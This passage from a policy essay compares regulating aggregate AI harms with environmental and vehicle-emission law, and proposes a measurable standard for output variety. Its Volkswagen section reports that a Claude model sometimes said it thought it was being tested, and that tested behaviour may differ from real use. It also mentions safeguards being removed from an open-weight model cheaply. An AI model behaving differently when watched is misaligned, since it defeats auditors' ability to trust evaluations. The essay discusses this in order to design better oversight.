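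Smuha proposes borrowing three mechanisms from EU environmental law, which deals with similar problems caused by pollution. One is public oversight, including impact assessments that the public can comment on before a project goes ahead. EU law now provides much of this oversight for AI. Regulators can investigate and impose fines, and the largest developers and services must assess their risks. From December 2027, public bodies will also have to assess how their use of high-risk AI affects fundamental rights. But none of these rules gives the public a right to comment before a model is released.

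Smuha also wanted an independent body to monitor AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency monitors air and water. Today's nearest equivalents are an annual report on systemic risks under the DSA and a scientific panel that can send warnings to the AI Office. Neither regularly measures conditions across society, such as the slant of political information or the variety of published writing. Smuha expected such monitoring to be difficult because the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, and suggested building on existing indices that break the rule of law into concrete parts.

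The remaining mechanism is a set of rights that let people obtain information, take part in decisions and challenge them in court without having to show that they were harmed. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained none of these. The final Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a national authority, and approved consumer organisations can sue over breaches that harm consumers collectively. These are real improvements, but both apply only when a rule has been broken, and no rule prohibits a slight slant in outputs or a loss of variety among them.

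Smuha also criticized the proposal for judging high-risk systems one at a time and ignoring the cumulative or long-term effects of their widespread use. That criticism applies almost unchanged to the final act, which is why Šucha was still calling for cumulative assessment in 2026.

### Cumulative effects in US environmental review

The United States once had a general rule on cumulative environmental effects. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, though it does not forbid damage. Regulations issued in 1978 defined a cumulative impact as the effect of a project when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carries them out. Under these regulations, such impacts could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

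Under that definition, an agency deciding whether to let someone fill one of Odum's small tracts of marsh had to consider the tracts already lost and those likely to follow.

The regulations also barred agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by breaking a project into small parts. Otherwise, a highway department could divide a long road into short sections and find that none had a significant effect. Courts developed a similar test, asking whether each section would be useful if nobody built the rest.

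AI developers could split up changes without meaning to. Suppose a company updates its assistant every two weeks, and each update adds a tenth of a point to the lean. No update would seem important enough to trigger a special assessment under the DSA, yet after a year the lean would have grown by 2.6 points. The DSA's annual assessment offers some protection if the company compares the current model with last year's. The larger difference is that the 1978 definition would have required a developer to add its own lean to those of its competitors, which EU law does not clearly require.

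The US rule has since largely disappeared. The first Trump administration removed the definition in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In 2025 the White House withdrew the regulations altogether, which it could do without Congress because the definition was not in the statute. Agencies now follow their own procedures.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court also narrowed what courts can require agencies to study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The Court held that the agency approving the railway did not have to study the effects of extra drilling at one end or extra refining at the other, because those were separate projects. It also told judges to defer to agencies on how far a review should extend.

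The Court was concerned that reviews had become slow and almost limitless. The agency's report on the railway already ran to more than 3,600 pages. An AI rule that required developers to consider every other source of influence on public opinion would have the same weakness. A narrower duty, covering a few named effects and the largest assistants, would be more practical. Someone other than the developers would probably still have to combine the results, since competitors do not share their data.

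### US consumer and AI law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices across most of the US economy. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people".

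Courts have accepted this reasoning. In the 1980s the FTC acted against Orkin, a pest control company that had raised the fees on contracts promising a fixed price. The increases brought in more than $7 million from about 207,000 contracts, or roughly $34 each, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1988 that the injury was substantial. Each customer had a valid complaint, however, so the case involved many small individual harms rather than a harm that existed only in aggregate.

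For a purer case, suppose a shopping assistant recommends reasonable products but slightly favours expensive ones, adding an average of five cents to each of 100 million purchases. Customers would lose $5 million in total without being able to point to a bad recommendation, and they could hardly avoid a bias they could not see. The voting-age lean is much harder to bring under this power because the FTC looks mainly for financial loss or danger to health and safety. The Constitution also limits the regulation of speech.

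State AI laws mostly deal with single outputs or disasters. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio but not in text, the subject of most research on convergence. SB 53, the state's main law on advanced models, requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident", which excludes harm that builds up slowly, however large the total.

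California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, addresses effects that build up in one person. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which will give the state a total across conversations.

### China's labels and test scores

China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. Some labels are visible, and others are hidden in a file's metadata. The hidden labels identify the company providing the service, so they could help divide a measured total among developers. Platforms must check for this metadata and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. Providers may supply a version without the visible label if a user asks for one, but they must keep a record for at least six months.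 Like the EU's marks, the labels do not limit how much AI content anyone produces.

China also requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard for generative AI requires at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of test questions to be acceptable, and allows the model to refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer. The 90% threshold summarises an audit of individual outputs, because each failing answer is itself forbidden. The refusal limit is closer to an output-wide standard, a legal limit on a property of a model's outputs taken together, because it allows a single cautious refusal but not a pattern of them. The same standard requires models to follow the state's political values, so it gives developers no reason to keep political answers balanced.

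## How did regulators handle water pollution from sources too many to inspect?

A regulator can enforce China's limit on refusals by testing each company's model. Much of the pollution in American rivers is harder to control, because thousands of fields may drain into one river and nobody can measure what each one adds. The Clean Water Act of 1972 set strict rules for pollution from pipes and left pollution from farms mostly to the states.

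The Clean Water Act requires a factory or sewage plant to have a permit that limits what it discharges. An inspector can sample the water at the outlet and compare the result with the permit. Most fields, lawns and roads are nonpoint sources and need no permit. Congress told the states to plan for this kind of pollution, and in 1987 it added grants for projects that landowners could join voluntarily. Some members of Congress called this voluntary approach a starting point, to be changed if it did not clean up the water, according to GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2013), a review by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress.

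### Why most farms have no permit

The economists John Braden and Kathleen Segerson describe the difficulty of measuring pollution from farms in AERE's *The Management of Nonpoint-Source Pollution* (1991), a collection of workshop papers. Nitrogen leaves a field across its whole area, so measuring the loss would take instruments all over the field, which would cost too much. Officials can find out how much fertiliser a farmer buys, but the amount that reaches the water also depends on the soil, the crop and how the farmer spreads the fertiliser.

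Weather adds to the problem. If two farmers spread the same amount of fertiliser on the same day and a storm hits only one of the farms, that farm may lose several times as much nitrogen as the other. Measuring nitrogen in the river doesn't show who is responsible, because the total reflects the rain and every farm upstream.

Politics also played a part. In 1977 Congress exempted drainage from irrigated fields from permits, even though it often leaves through a ditch or pipe that an inspector could sample. Large feedlots do need permits, because the law classes them as point sources. For other farm pollution, US policy has historically relied on "carrots" that encourage farmers to change their methods voluntarily (Segerson and Wu, 2006, *Nonpoint pollution control*).

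### Dividing up what a river can carry

When a river is still too dirty, the Act requires the state to calculate a total maximum daily load, which is the most of a pollutant that the river can receive and still meet its standard. The state starts by deciding what the water is for, such as drinking, swimming or fishing, and sets a standard to suit. It then works out how much of the pollutant the river can carry and divides that amount:

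total maximum daily load = shares of permitted sources + shares of diffuse sources + safety margin.

The safety margin allows for errors in the calculation. The state must also consider the seasons, since a river can carry less pollution when it is low in summer. EPA reviews the result and, if it rejects it, has 30 days to write its own.

Suppose a river carries 500 million litres of water a day, and the standard allows 2 milligrams of nitrogen per litre. If no nitrogen breaks down on the way, the river can carry 1,000 kilograms a day. It now carries 1,600, of which 500 come from sewage plants and factories and 1,100 from farms. The state sets aside 100 kilograms as a safety margin, allots 250 to the permitted sources and leaves 650 for the farms:

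250 + 650 + 100 = 1,000.

Officials write the 250 kilograms into the plants' permits, which forces the plants to halve their discharges. The farms have no permits, so their 650 kilograms is only a target in the plan. If they keep releasing 1,100 kilograms, no farmer has broken the law, and the river carries 1,350 kilograms, or 2.7 milligrams per litre. The river would still exceed the limit if the plants discharged nothing.

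States can pass their own farm rules, but the Clean Water Act gives EPA no direct power to make landowners act. EPA asks for "reasonable assurances" that farms will cut their pollution, but these can lack detail. When water experts reviewed 25 older plans for GAO, they found that 12 contained little or no information about what needed to be done or who should do it.

EPA tried to fix this in 2000 with a rule that would have required every plan to include specific actions, a schedule and a way to check progress. Congress responded by barring the agency from spending money on the rule for two budget years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Total Maximum Daily Load (TMDL) Program*, EPA signed the rule before the ban became law but later withdrew it.

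Most states had been slow to set these limits. They had completed only 122 by 1996, when citizen groups were suing EPA over the delay, but 49,230 by 2012.

### Paying farmers to change their methods

The main tool for farms is a subsidy for "best management practices", such as planting trees along a stream, fencing out cattle or storing manure safely. The government usually pays part of the cost, and an adviser helps the farmer plan the work. Stephenson, Shabman and colleagues argue in *Confronting our Agricultural Nonpoint Source Control Policy Problem* that more money alone would not make these programmes succeed. A strip of trees mainly benefits people downstream, so a farmer who pays even a fifth of the cost may lose money on it.

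The programmes also reward farmers for installing a practice, whatever it does for the water. In the Chesapeake Bay region, officials estimate the benefit with a computer model, which in simplified form calculates

credit = average runoff per acre × assumed removal rate × acres treated.

Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a 250-acre farm where 80% of the pollution comes from 25 acres. Suppose the farm loses 5,000 pounds of nitrogen a year, an average of 20 pounds per acre, and the farmer treats 25 acres with a practice that removes 30%. The official credit is 150 pounds, whichever acres the farmer chooses. The practice would actually prevent 1,200 pounds of nitrogen loss on the 25 most polluting acres, but only about 33 pounds on any other 25.

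Advisers have little reason to look for the land that pollutes most, because their agencies count contracts. An adviser gets the same credit for signing up a willing farmer with a clean farm as for signing up a reluctant neighbour with a dirty one, and the willing farmer is easier to persuade. Neighbouring farms can differ greatly, as in one part of the Chesapeake region, where the balance of phosphorus entering and leaving adjacent farms varied by a factor of ten.

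Stephenson and colleagues propose paying farmers for the pollution they prevent, measured directly where possible and estimated with detailed models of individual fields elsewhere. They also suggest making some producers legally responsible for limiting their pollution but letting them choose how. For chickens and pigs, the large companies that hire farmers to raise the animals could be held responsible, so the regulator would deal with far fewer parties.

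### Trading between sewage plants and farms

Preventing a kilogram of nitrogen pollution often costs less on a farm than at a sewage plant that has already made the easy cuts. Some states therefore let a plant meet part of its permit by paying farmers to cut their pollution. Since nobody can be sure how much a farm practice reduces pollution, the plant usually has to buy more reductions than it needs. An early scheme at Dillon Reservoir in Colorado, from the 1980s, required two units of reduction for every unit of credit.

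Suppose a plant must cut its pollution by another 100 kilograms a day, which would cost $20 per kilogram at the plant and $5 on nearby farms. At a trading ratio of two to one, the plant buys 200 kilograms of farm reductions for $1,000 and saves $1,000. If the farms deliver only half of what they sold, the river is no worse off than if the plant had made the cut itself. If they deliver 30%, the river receives 40 kilograms more pollution. A ratio of four to one would protect the river better, but the farm reductions would then cost $2,000, the same as cutting at the plant, and the plant would have no reason to trade.

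Ratios can also account for distance, because some nitrogen from a farm far upstream disappears before it reaches the water that the plan protects.

The plant trades only because its permit limits what it can discharge. Farmers can sell reductions but never have to buy any, so trading mostly changes who makes the plant's cuts. In the earlier example, one-for-one trades would still leave the river with 1,350 kilograms. Some schemes require a farm to make its own share of the plan's cuts before it can sell any. This stops a plant from claiming cuts that the plan already counts on, but it leaves farmers with fewer cheap reductions to sell.

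### What the Clean Water Act achieved

Permits have worked far better than voluntary programmes. In a GAO survey, state officials reported that 83% of the plans at least five years old had met their targets for point sources, compared with 20% for nonpoint sources. Both figures may be too high, because the officials were judging plans they were responsible for carrying out, but that would not easily explain such a wide gap. More than half of the river miles that states had assessed still failed their standards. EPA had estimated that restoring all the waters damaged by nonpoint pollution would take more than 1,000 years at past rates of funding and progress.

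GAO recommended that Congress reconsider the voluntary approach and that EPA write stronger rules for the plans. By 2017 Congress had not acted. EPA said in 2020 that it lacked the authority to write such rules, and according to GAO it had not changed its position by December 2023. GAO disagrees that EPA lacks the authority.

Controlling pollution from pipes worked, but it was also expensive. Keiser and Shapiro, in *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, found that the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. Federal grants for city sewage plants, which accounted for $650 billion of spending, caused some of the improvement. Making one mile of river fishable for a year cost about $1.5 million. The Regulatory Review's *Diving Into the Benefits of the Clean Water Act* (2019) reports that homes near the cleaner water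 rose in value by only about a quarter of the grants' cost.

House prices leave out some benefits, such as those to visitors who live far away. A broader review, *US Water Pollution Regulation over the Past Half Century* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2019), finds that most recent studies put the benefits of cleaner rivers and lakes below the costs, but warns that they may miss important benefits. The low returns don't show that farm rules would be a bad investment. Where farms can cut pollution more cheaply than sewage plants, exempting them is one reason clean water has cost so much.

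### The Chesapeake Bay

The Chesapeake Bay on the US east coast is the largest body of water with a total maximum daily load. It receives water from six states and Washington, D.C. The region's 83,000 farms are by far the largest source of the nitrogen and phosphorus that pollute it, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Should new Chesapeake cleanup goals have a greater dose of reality* (2023). These nutrients feed algae, which can leave parts of the bay with too little oxygen for fish.

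The states nearest Chesapeake Bay agreed in 1987 to cut nutrients by 40% by 2000, but missed that target. They also missed the 2010 deadline in a new agreement. In 2010 EPA set a legal limit on pollution for the whole bay, and the states had until 2025 to put the necessary measures in place. The limit survived a court challenge from farm groups.

The states missed that deadline too. By 2025, nitrogen entering the bay had fallen from 297.1 million pounds a year in 2009 to 252.7 million, 57% of the way to the goal of 219.5 million (Chesapeake Bay Program, *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals*). The states got 90% of the way to their phosphorus goal and met the one for sediment. Upgrades to sewage plants accounted for 64% of the nitrogen cuts. Farms and other diffuse sources contributed the most to the cuts after 2020, perhaps partly because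 the plants had less left to cut.

Even the 57% may be too high, because it comes from the model that credits practices without measuring their results. Stephenson and colleagues cite an analysis of water samples that found little evidence of a fall in farm pollution between 1992 and 2012. *The nonpoint source challenge* (Easton, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that officials may have overestimated how well the practices work. Another possible reason is that nutrients from past decades are still moving through the soil and groundwater. If so, some of the work farmers have already done will help the bay later.

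In December 2025 the states and EPA signed a new agreement, described in its text as voluntary. The Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay Watershed Agreement* (2025) gives them until the end of 2030 to revise the pollution targets and until 2040 to meet them. Don Boesch, a marine scientist who has long followed the cleanup, told Inside Climate News that adding 15 years after 38 years of trying "stretches credibility" (*After Missing 2025 Goals, Chesapeake Bay Leaders Agree on Longer Timeline*).

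EPA has legal powers to use against states that fall behind, but the environmental lawyer Jon Mueller told the same outlet that the agency had refused to use any of them. That weakens the voluntary approach. Segerson and Wu show mathematically that voluntary programmes can meet a target cheaply if farmers believe that missing it will bring something worse, such as a charge based on the total pollution. The federal commitment also became less certain in September 2026, when President Trump rescinded the 2009 order that had organised the federal part of the cleanup (Willis 2026, *Trump rescinds Obama-era order that overhauled Chesapeake Bay cleanup*). Federal regulators have since said that they are not backing out.

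### Denmark's nitrogen quotas

Denmark chose binding rules. Farmland covers about 60% of the country, and in the 1980s dead fish and lobsters in its coastal waters turned nitrogen into a national political issue. Since the 1990s, each farm has had a yearly nitrogen quota based on its crops and soil, and farmers who exceed it can be fined. Farmers must report the fertiliser and manure they use, and officials can check these reports against the sales that suppliers report, so nobody has to measure what runs off the field.

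In 1998 the Danish government set the quotas 10% below the amount that would have earned farmers the most money. It also required more manure storage and more winter crops that take up leftover nitrogen. *Policies for agricultural nitrogen management*, a 2014 review by Tommy Dalgaard and colleagues, found that the average nitrogen surplus (what farms bring in minus what leaves in their products) had fallen from about 170 kilograms per hectare to below 100 in 30 years. Nitrogen leaching from the soil below the crops' roots had halved, and farms had kept up their production. Because Denmark introduced many measures together, these changes can't be attributed to the quotas alone.

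Farmers objected that the quotas reduced their harvests and the protein in their grain, and the gap between the quotas and the most profitable amount grew over time. The quotas lost political support, and in December 2015 a new government agreed to raise them back to that amount and rely more on measures aimed at particular areas. Binding rules had cut pollution substantially, but most of Denmark's coastal waters were still in poor condition. In 2024 the government, farmers' representatives and conservationists agreed to turn large areas of farmland into forest and nature, partly to reduce nitrogen.

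### Shares and practices for AI

Limits on the total pollution in American rivers worked mainly where regulators wrote them into individual polluters' permits. Limits on the total harm from AI would probably also work mainly where regulators divided them among developers. Suppose a government decides that the assistants people consult during a referendum campaign should together give at most one million more answers favouring one side than the other. Two developers supply all the answers, 60 million from A and 40 million from B. Unless the government divides the million between them, each can wait for the other to act. If it divides the million in proportion to their answers, A may have a surplus of 600,000 and B 400,000, so neither assistant may favour one side in more than 50.5% of its answers, a limit that an auditor can test on each model.

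A regulator could hold a handful of developers to their shares much more easily than it could 83,000 farms. But people who run open-weight models on their own computers are more like farmers, and a regulator would struggle to hold each of them to a share.

Practices are also easier to inspect than effects. Danish officials can check a farm's fertiliser accounts without tracing its nitrogen to the sea. An AI regulator could similarly check whether a developer had compared each new model with a fixed older one. But the developer could run every required test on topics where its model was already balanced, just as a farmer can plant trees beside the cleanest field under the Chesapeake credits. The regulator would therefore need to choose some of the topics and run its own tests, which would cost much less for a model than for a field.

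## Can the model be regulated instead of its millions of uses?

Drivers are as numerous as farmers, but a small number of manufacturers design vehicle engines. Regulators could therefore cut exhaust pollution from millions of vehicles by writing rules for manufacturers instead of drivers.

### Cars, petrol and household products

The United States has limited the pollution that new cars may emit per mile since the 1968 model year. A manufacturer can't sell a model until it passes a 30-minute test on a kind of treadmill. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, found that new cars' emissions of the three main regulated pollutants have fallen by more than 99% per mile. Carbon monoxide fell from 83 grams a mile in the 1960s to half a gram in 2020.

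Jacobsen and colleagues tested whether engines would have become cleaner without emission limits. They relied on California having stricter limits than the rest of the country, and on limits for cars and trucks tightening at different times. Emissions fell as the limits tightened, and the team attributes between half and all of the decline to the limits. It estimates that the benefits of the 2004–2016 standards were 10 to 15 times the costs.

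However, the standards hardly affect cars already on the road, and most of the pollution in any year comes from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old. Stricter limits can even keep old cars in use longer by making new ones more expensive.

Lead was easier to remove from petrol because oil doesn't naturally contain it. Refineries added it to improve engine performance. EPA (1973) announced limits on the average lead content of each refinery's petrol, and expected them to cost less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. After delays, the first limits took effect in 1979. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that lead in petrol had fallen by about 80% by the early 1980s. EPA then cut the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 by 1986, and a ban followed in 1996.

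Part of the 80% came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded petrol. The new cars needed it because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust. Manufacturers had fitted the converters to meet the exhaust standards, so that part of the fall also came from a rule on manufacturers.

The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between 1976–80 and 1988–91, according to national surveys summarised in LEAD Action News. Lead in hair also fell, from as much as 100 parts per million to 10 by 1990, in samples from 48 people described in the University of Utah's *Banning lead in gas worked. The proof is in our hair*. Neither figure isolates the effect of removing lead from petrol, because regulators were also restricting lead in paint and pipes, and most of Utah's smelters had closed by the 1970s. Motor racing was exempt from the ban on leaded petrol,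 so it provides a cleaner test. *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality* (Hollingsworth and Rudik, 2021) found that leaded racing fuel raised lead levels in the air, the rate of elevated blood lead and deaths among elderly people.

Regulators have also addressed household pollution by restricting what products contain. US states began banning phosphates, which feed algae, from laundry detergents in the 1970s, and manufacturers had dropped them nationwide by the mid-1990s. According to the US Geological Survey, untreated sewage contained about 11 milligrams of phosphorus per litre around 1970 and about 5 in the late 1990s. California limited the smog-forming solvents in hairspray to 80% of its weight in 1993 and 55% in 1999. An inspector can check compliance by buying a can and testing it, without knowing who uses hairspray or how often.

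### Averages across everything a firm sells

The early exhaust standards set a maximum for every vehicle. Since 2004, US standards have also set a fleet average, which a manufacturer must meet across all the cars it sells. From 2007 to 2016, no car could emit more than 0.14 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and the average could not exceed 0.07.

Suppose a manufacturer sells 600,000 small cars that emit 0.04 grams and 400,000 vans that emit 0.11. The average is 0.068, so the manufacturer passes. If it sells 500,000 of each, the average rises to 0.075 and it fails, although neither vehicle's emissions have changed. Fleet averaging therefore makes the manufacturer responsible for the mix that people buy, but lets it cut pollution wherever that costs least.

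How well a limit on an average works depends on what the average includes. EPA's first lead limits covered leaded and unleaded petrol together, so a refinery could comply by making more unleaded petrol, even if it added more lead to the leaded kind. In 1982 EPA began counting only leaded petrol. It also let refineries average with one another, so one that used less lead than allowed could sell the rest of its allowance to another. Newell and Rogers report that trading and saving allowances cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but probably also increased violations.

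Standards based on averages per mile or per gallon don't limit total emissions. If people drive twice as far, a fleet that meets its standard emits twice as much.

### For and against rules on models

A few AI developers serve most users, and each can change millions of answers at once, as OpenAI did when a GPT-4o update made the model more flattering. Rules for these developers would therefore reach more people than rules for schools, offices and homes could.

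In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue for regulating AI as a technology as well as by its uses. They write that there are too many uses to police, and that separate laws for each would be slow, expensive and full of gaps. Rules that apply during development could also catch subtle, unforeseen harms, which helps when each use looks harmless.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues disagree in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025). The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, and these uses raise different concerns. A rule for the model has to ignore those differences, so it tends to rely on things that are easy to measure, such as computing power, and ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Firms can also redesign a product to avoid a technical definition. When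 the EU restricted crops altered by one genetic technique, seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which the rules did not cover.

Wang and colleagues would accept a technical rule if three conditions hold. Rules aimed at uses must be impractical, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the drawbacks. Aggregate harms easily meet the first condition, because no single use is at fault. The second would be hard to meet for convergence, since researchers have shown a loss of variety much more clearly than any damage from it.

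This criticism applies only partly to a standard for a model's outputs as a whole, such as China's limit on how often a model may refuse to answer. Such a standard measures the answers people receive instead of the computing power behind them, and a regulator can apply it to just one kind of question.

### A worked standard for variety

Suppose a regulator wants to prevent an assistant from giving everyone the same ideas. It could limit the repeat rate, the chance that two people who ask the same open question get the same main idea. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that use idea *i*, the repeat rate is

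*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

An assistant that divides its answers evenly among five ideas has a repeat rate of 0.2. An assistant that gives one idea 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each has a repeat rate of 0.65.

Variety needs its own limit because a model's outputs can become less varied while their average stays right. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) describes this tendency in models that predicted Americans' earnings and wrote abstracts for scientific papers. The voting-age assistant could likewise favour each side half the time but always give the same two arguments.

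The regulator could choose its prompts as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended questions that users had asked a chatbot, selected 100, including a request for a social media page motto, and generated 50 answers to each from every model. Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs, so testing a model on all 100 questions would produce 5,000 answers and 122,500 comparisons. The regulator would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

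The metric is harder to get right. Jiang and colleagues scored how similar answers were in meaning, as Doshi and Hauser did with stories, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. An answer that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief may score as similar because they share a topic, length and tone. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs expressing different ideas, so some repetition remains after allowing for this.

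Labelling the main idea of each answer avoids the problem, and an AI model can do the labelling, as Claude Fable 5 did for Schaeffer and colleagues. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Another 132 answers listed several metaphors. The full set of answers was about as varied as if it had used six comparisons equally often, but that number fell below two when the lists were excluded. A regulator would have to decide how to count lists, because a developer could meet the standard by adding them to every answer. The lists would do less to vary the metaphors people use if most users took the first suggestion.

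The limit should ideally reflect how often people repeat one another. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so a high repeat rate might match human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online in a small trial but suspected that AI had written most of them. Writing from before ChatGPT avoids this problem, and the *New York Times* debates that Kim and colleagues used could supply one baseline. Alternatively, the regulator could start from what the best current models achieve and tighten the limit in steps, as EPA did with cars.

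Finally, the regulator has to weight each type of question by how often people ask it. Suppose the average repeat rate may not exceed 0.30, and the rate for any single type may not exceed 0.40. This is much like the car standards, which combined an average with a maximum. The figures below are invented.

| Type of question | Share of use | Repeat rate | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
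| Brainstorming | 20% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Advice with no single right answer | 30% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.31** | **0.28** |

The assistant fails both limits at first, then passes after its developer makes the brainstorming answers more varied. As with leaded and unleaded petrol, it matters what is counted. If factual questions counted, the developer could not vary those answers without making some of them wrong. If requests for random numbers counted, the developer could use them to lower the average while brainstorming stayed as repetitive as before.

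The same steps would work for the rate at which an assistant agrees with mistaken users. But an assistant could reach a rate of zero by contradicting everybody, so the regulator would also need to limit how often the assistant contradicts users who are right. The regulator could measure both rates by asking each question twice, once as a user who has the facts right and once as a user who has them wrong.

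### What developers can change, and at what cost

Rewording a prompt is the easiest way to increase variety, and a developer can do it without involving the user. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on 12 topics. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images worked best, raising one measure of variety within each model by 66%. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%.

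The number of distinct ideas hardly rose, though. It went from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, and that increase could be chance. The share of answers with no clear main idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so some of the added variety may have been vagueness or unusual wording. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the answers got better or worse.

Changing how a model picks each word seems less promising. Developers can make unlikely words more probable by raising the model's *temperature* setting, but this adds incoherence faster than novelty, according to work reviewed in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026). Jiang and colleagues' figure of 61% of pairs above 0.8 comes from their test of min-p, a method intended to add variety while keeping the text coherent. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the data behind min-p never showed that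 it increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

Changes to training could have a more lasting effect. Rios-Sialer's review finds that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant reduces variety. Jiang and colleagues want developers to address this so that users get varied answers by default, but they did not test a change to training. Some of the uniformity is deliberate, because the same training teaches models to avoid dangerous answers. A variety standard would also need a minimum for quality and safety, because otherwise the easiest way to comply would be to make some answers worse. Perhaps people could check this by rating old and new answers without knowing which is which.

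### Every model could pass while all stay alike

Suppose four equally popular assistants each divide their answers evenly among five ideas. If all four use the same five ideas, two people chosen at random have a 20% chance of getting the same one. If each assistant has five ideas of its own, the chance is only 5%. Each assistant has a repeat rate of 0.2 in both cases, so all four pass the standard either way.

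Models from different developers resemble one another, but it is unclear how much. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the answers of pairs of models. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". But Schaeffer and colleagues found similarities near the bottom of that range between answers with different ideas, so a score that low may reflect little more than that the models were answering the same question.

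In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike, which came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable and one if each model's answers formed a separate group. Eight suggests partial convergence, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 independent writers.

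A regulator could measure the pooled repeat rate across all the large assistants, weighted by use, and tighten every developer's limit if the rate was too high. This might not work well. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, the poet prompt raised variety within models by 66% on one measure but variety between models by only 26%, and another measure showed no clear gain between models. A developer would also need to know its competitors' answers to avoid duplicating them.

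A variety standard could itself make models more alike if every developer trained its model on the same public questions and added the same supposedly unusual ideas. Keeping the questions secret and changing them regularly would reduce this risk. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) warns of a similar effect from rules focused too heavily on accuracy, which could push developers towards "safer" answers that leave out dissenting views.

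### Volkswagen and behaviour under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official exhaust test because their software recognised it. The test prescribes a car's speed at every second, and the steering wheel doesn't turn while the car is on a treadmill. When the software detected these conditions, it switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the controls did much less. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by driving the cars around California with portable instruments. One model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The scandal cost Volkswagen $22 billion, which Jacobsen and colleagues describe as the largest car settlement in US history.

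An AI model might also behave differently when tested, even if nobody designed it to. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. Tests can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. The product people use adds hidden instructions, memory and web search to the model, and any of these could change how varied its answers are. Goemans and colleagues point out that such additions cost little compared with training and that developers can't anticipate all of them. A regulator should therefore test the finished product and retest it when the developer changes it.

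Auditors could do the equivalent of a road test by asking questions through ordinary accounts, at unpredictable times and in the words that real users choose. They could also have the developer calculate the repeat rate on real conversations inside its own systems, so that no outsider needs to read them. Real users ask different questions from test users, so the two rates would never match exactly, but a rate of 0.25 in the test and 0.45 in real use would justify an investigation. Air regulators similarly use roadside infrared sensors, which are often wrong about individual cars but are hard to evade with software designed to recognise a laboratory test.

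Checks after sale also change how firms prepare for the test. Manufacturers must test samples of cars that are several years old, and EPA audits some of the results. Between 1975 and 2008, emissions recalls affected 80 million vehicles, about 16% of those sold, though some recalls involved only minor changes. Engineers told Jacobsen and colleagues that manufacturers usually aim well below the limit to avoid recalls. AI developers who expected checks on real conversations would have a similar reason to leave a margin.

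### Models that people can alter

Altering an open-weight model can be very cheap. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. Removing a feature that makes answers more varied would probably be just as easy.

This matters less for convergence than for weapons or cyberattacks, where one altered model can do great damage. Convergence requires many people to receive similar answers. If thousands of people altered their models in different ways, the answers would probably become more varied. An altered version could still cause convergence if it became popular, but a regulator could then apply the standard to the company that offers it to the public.

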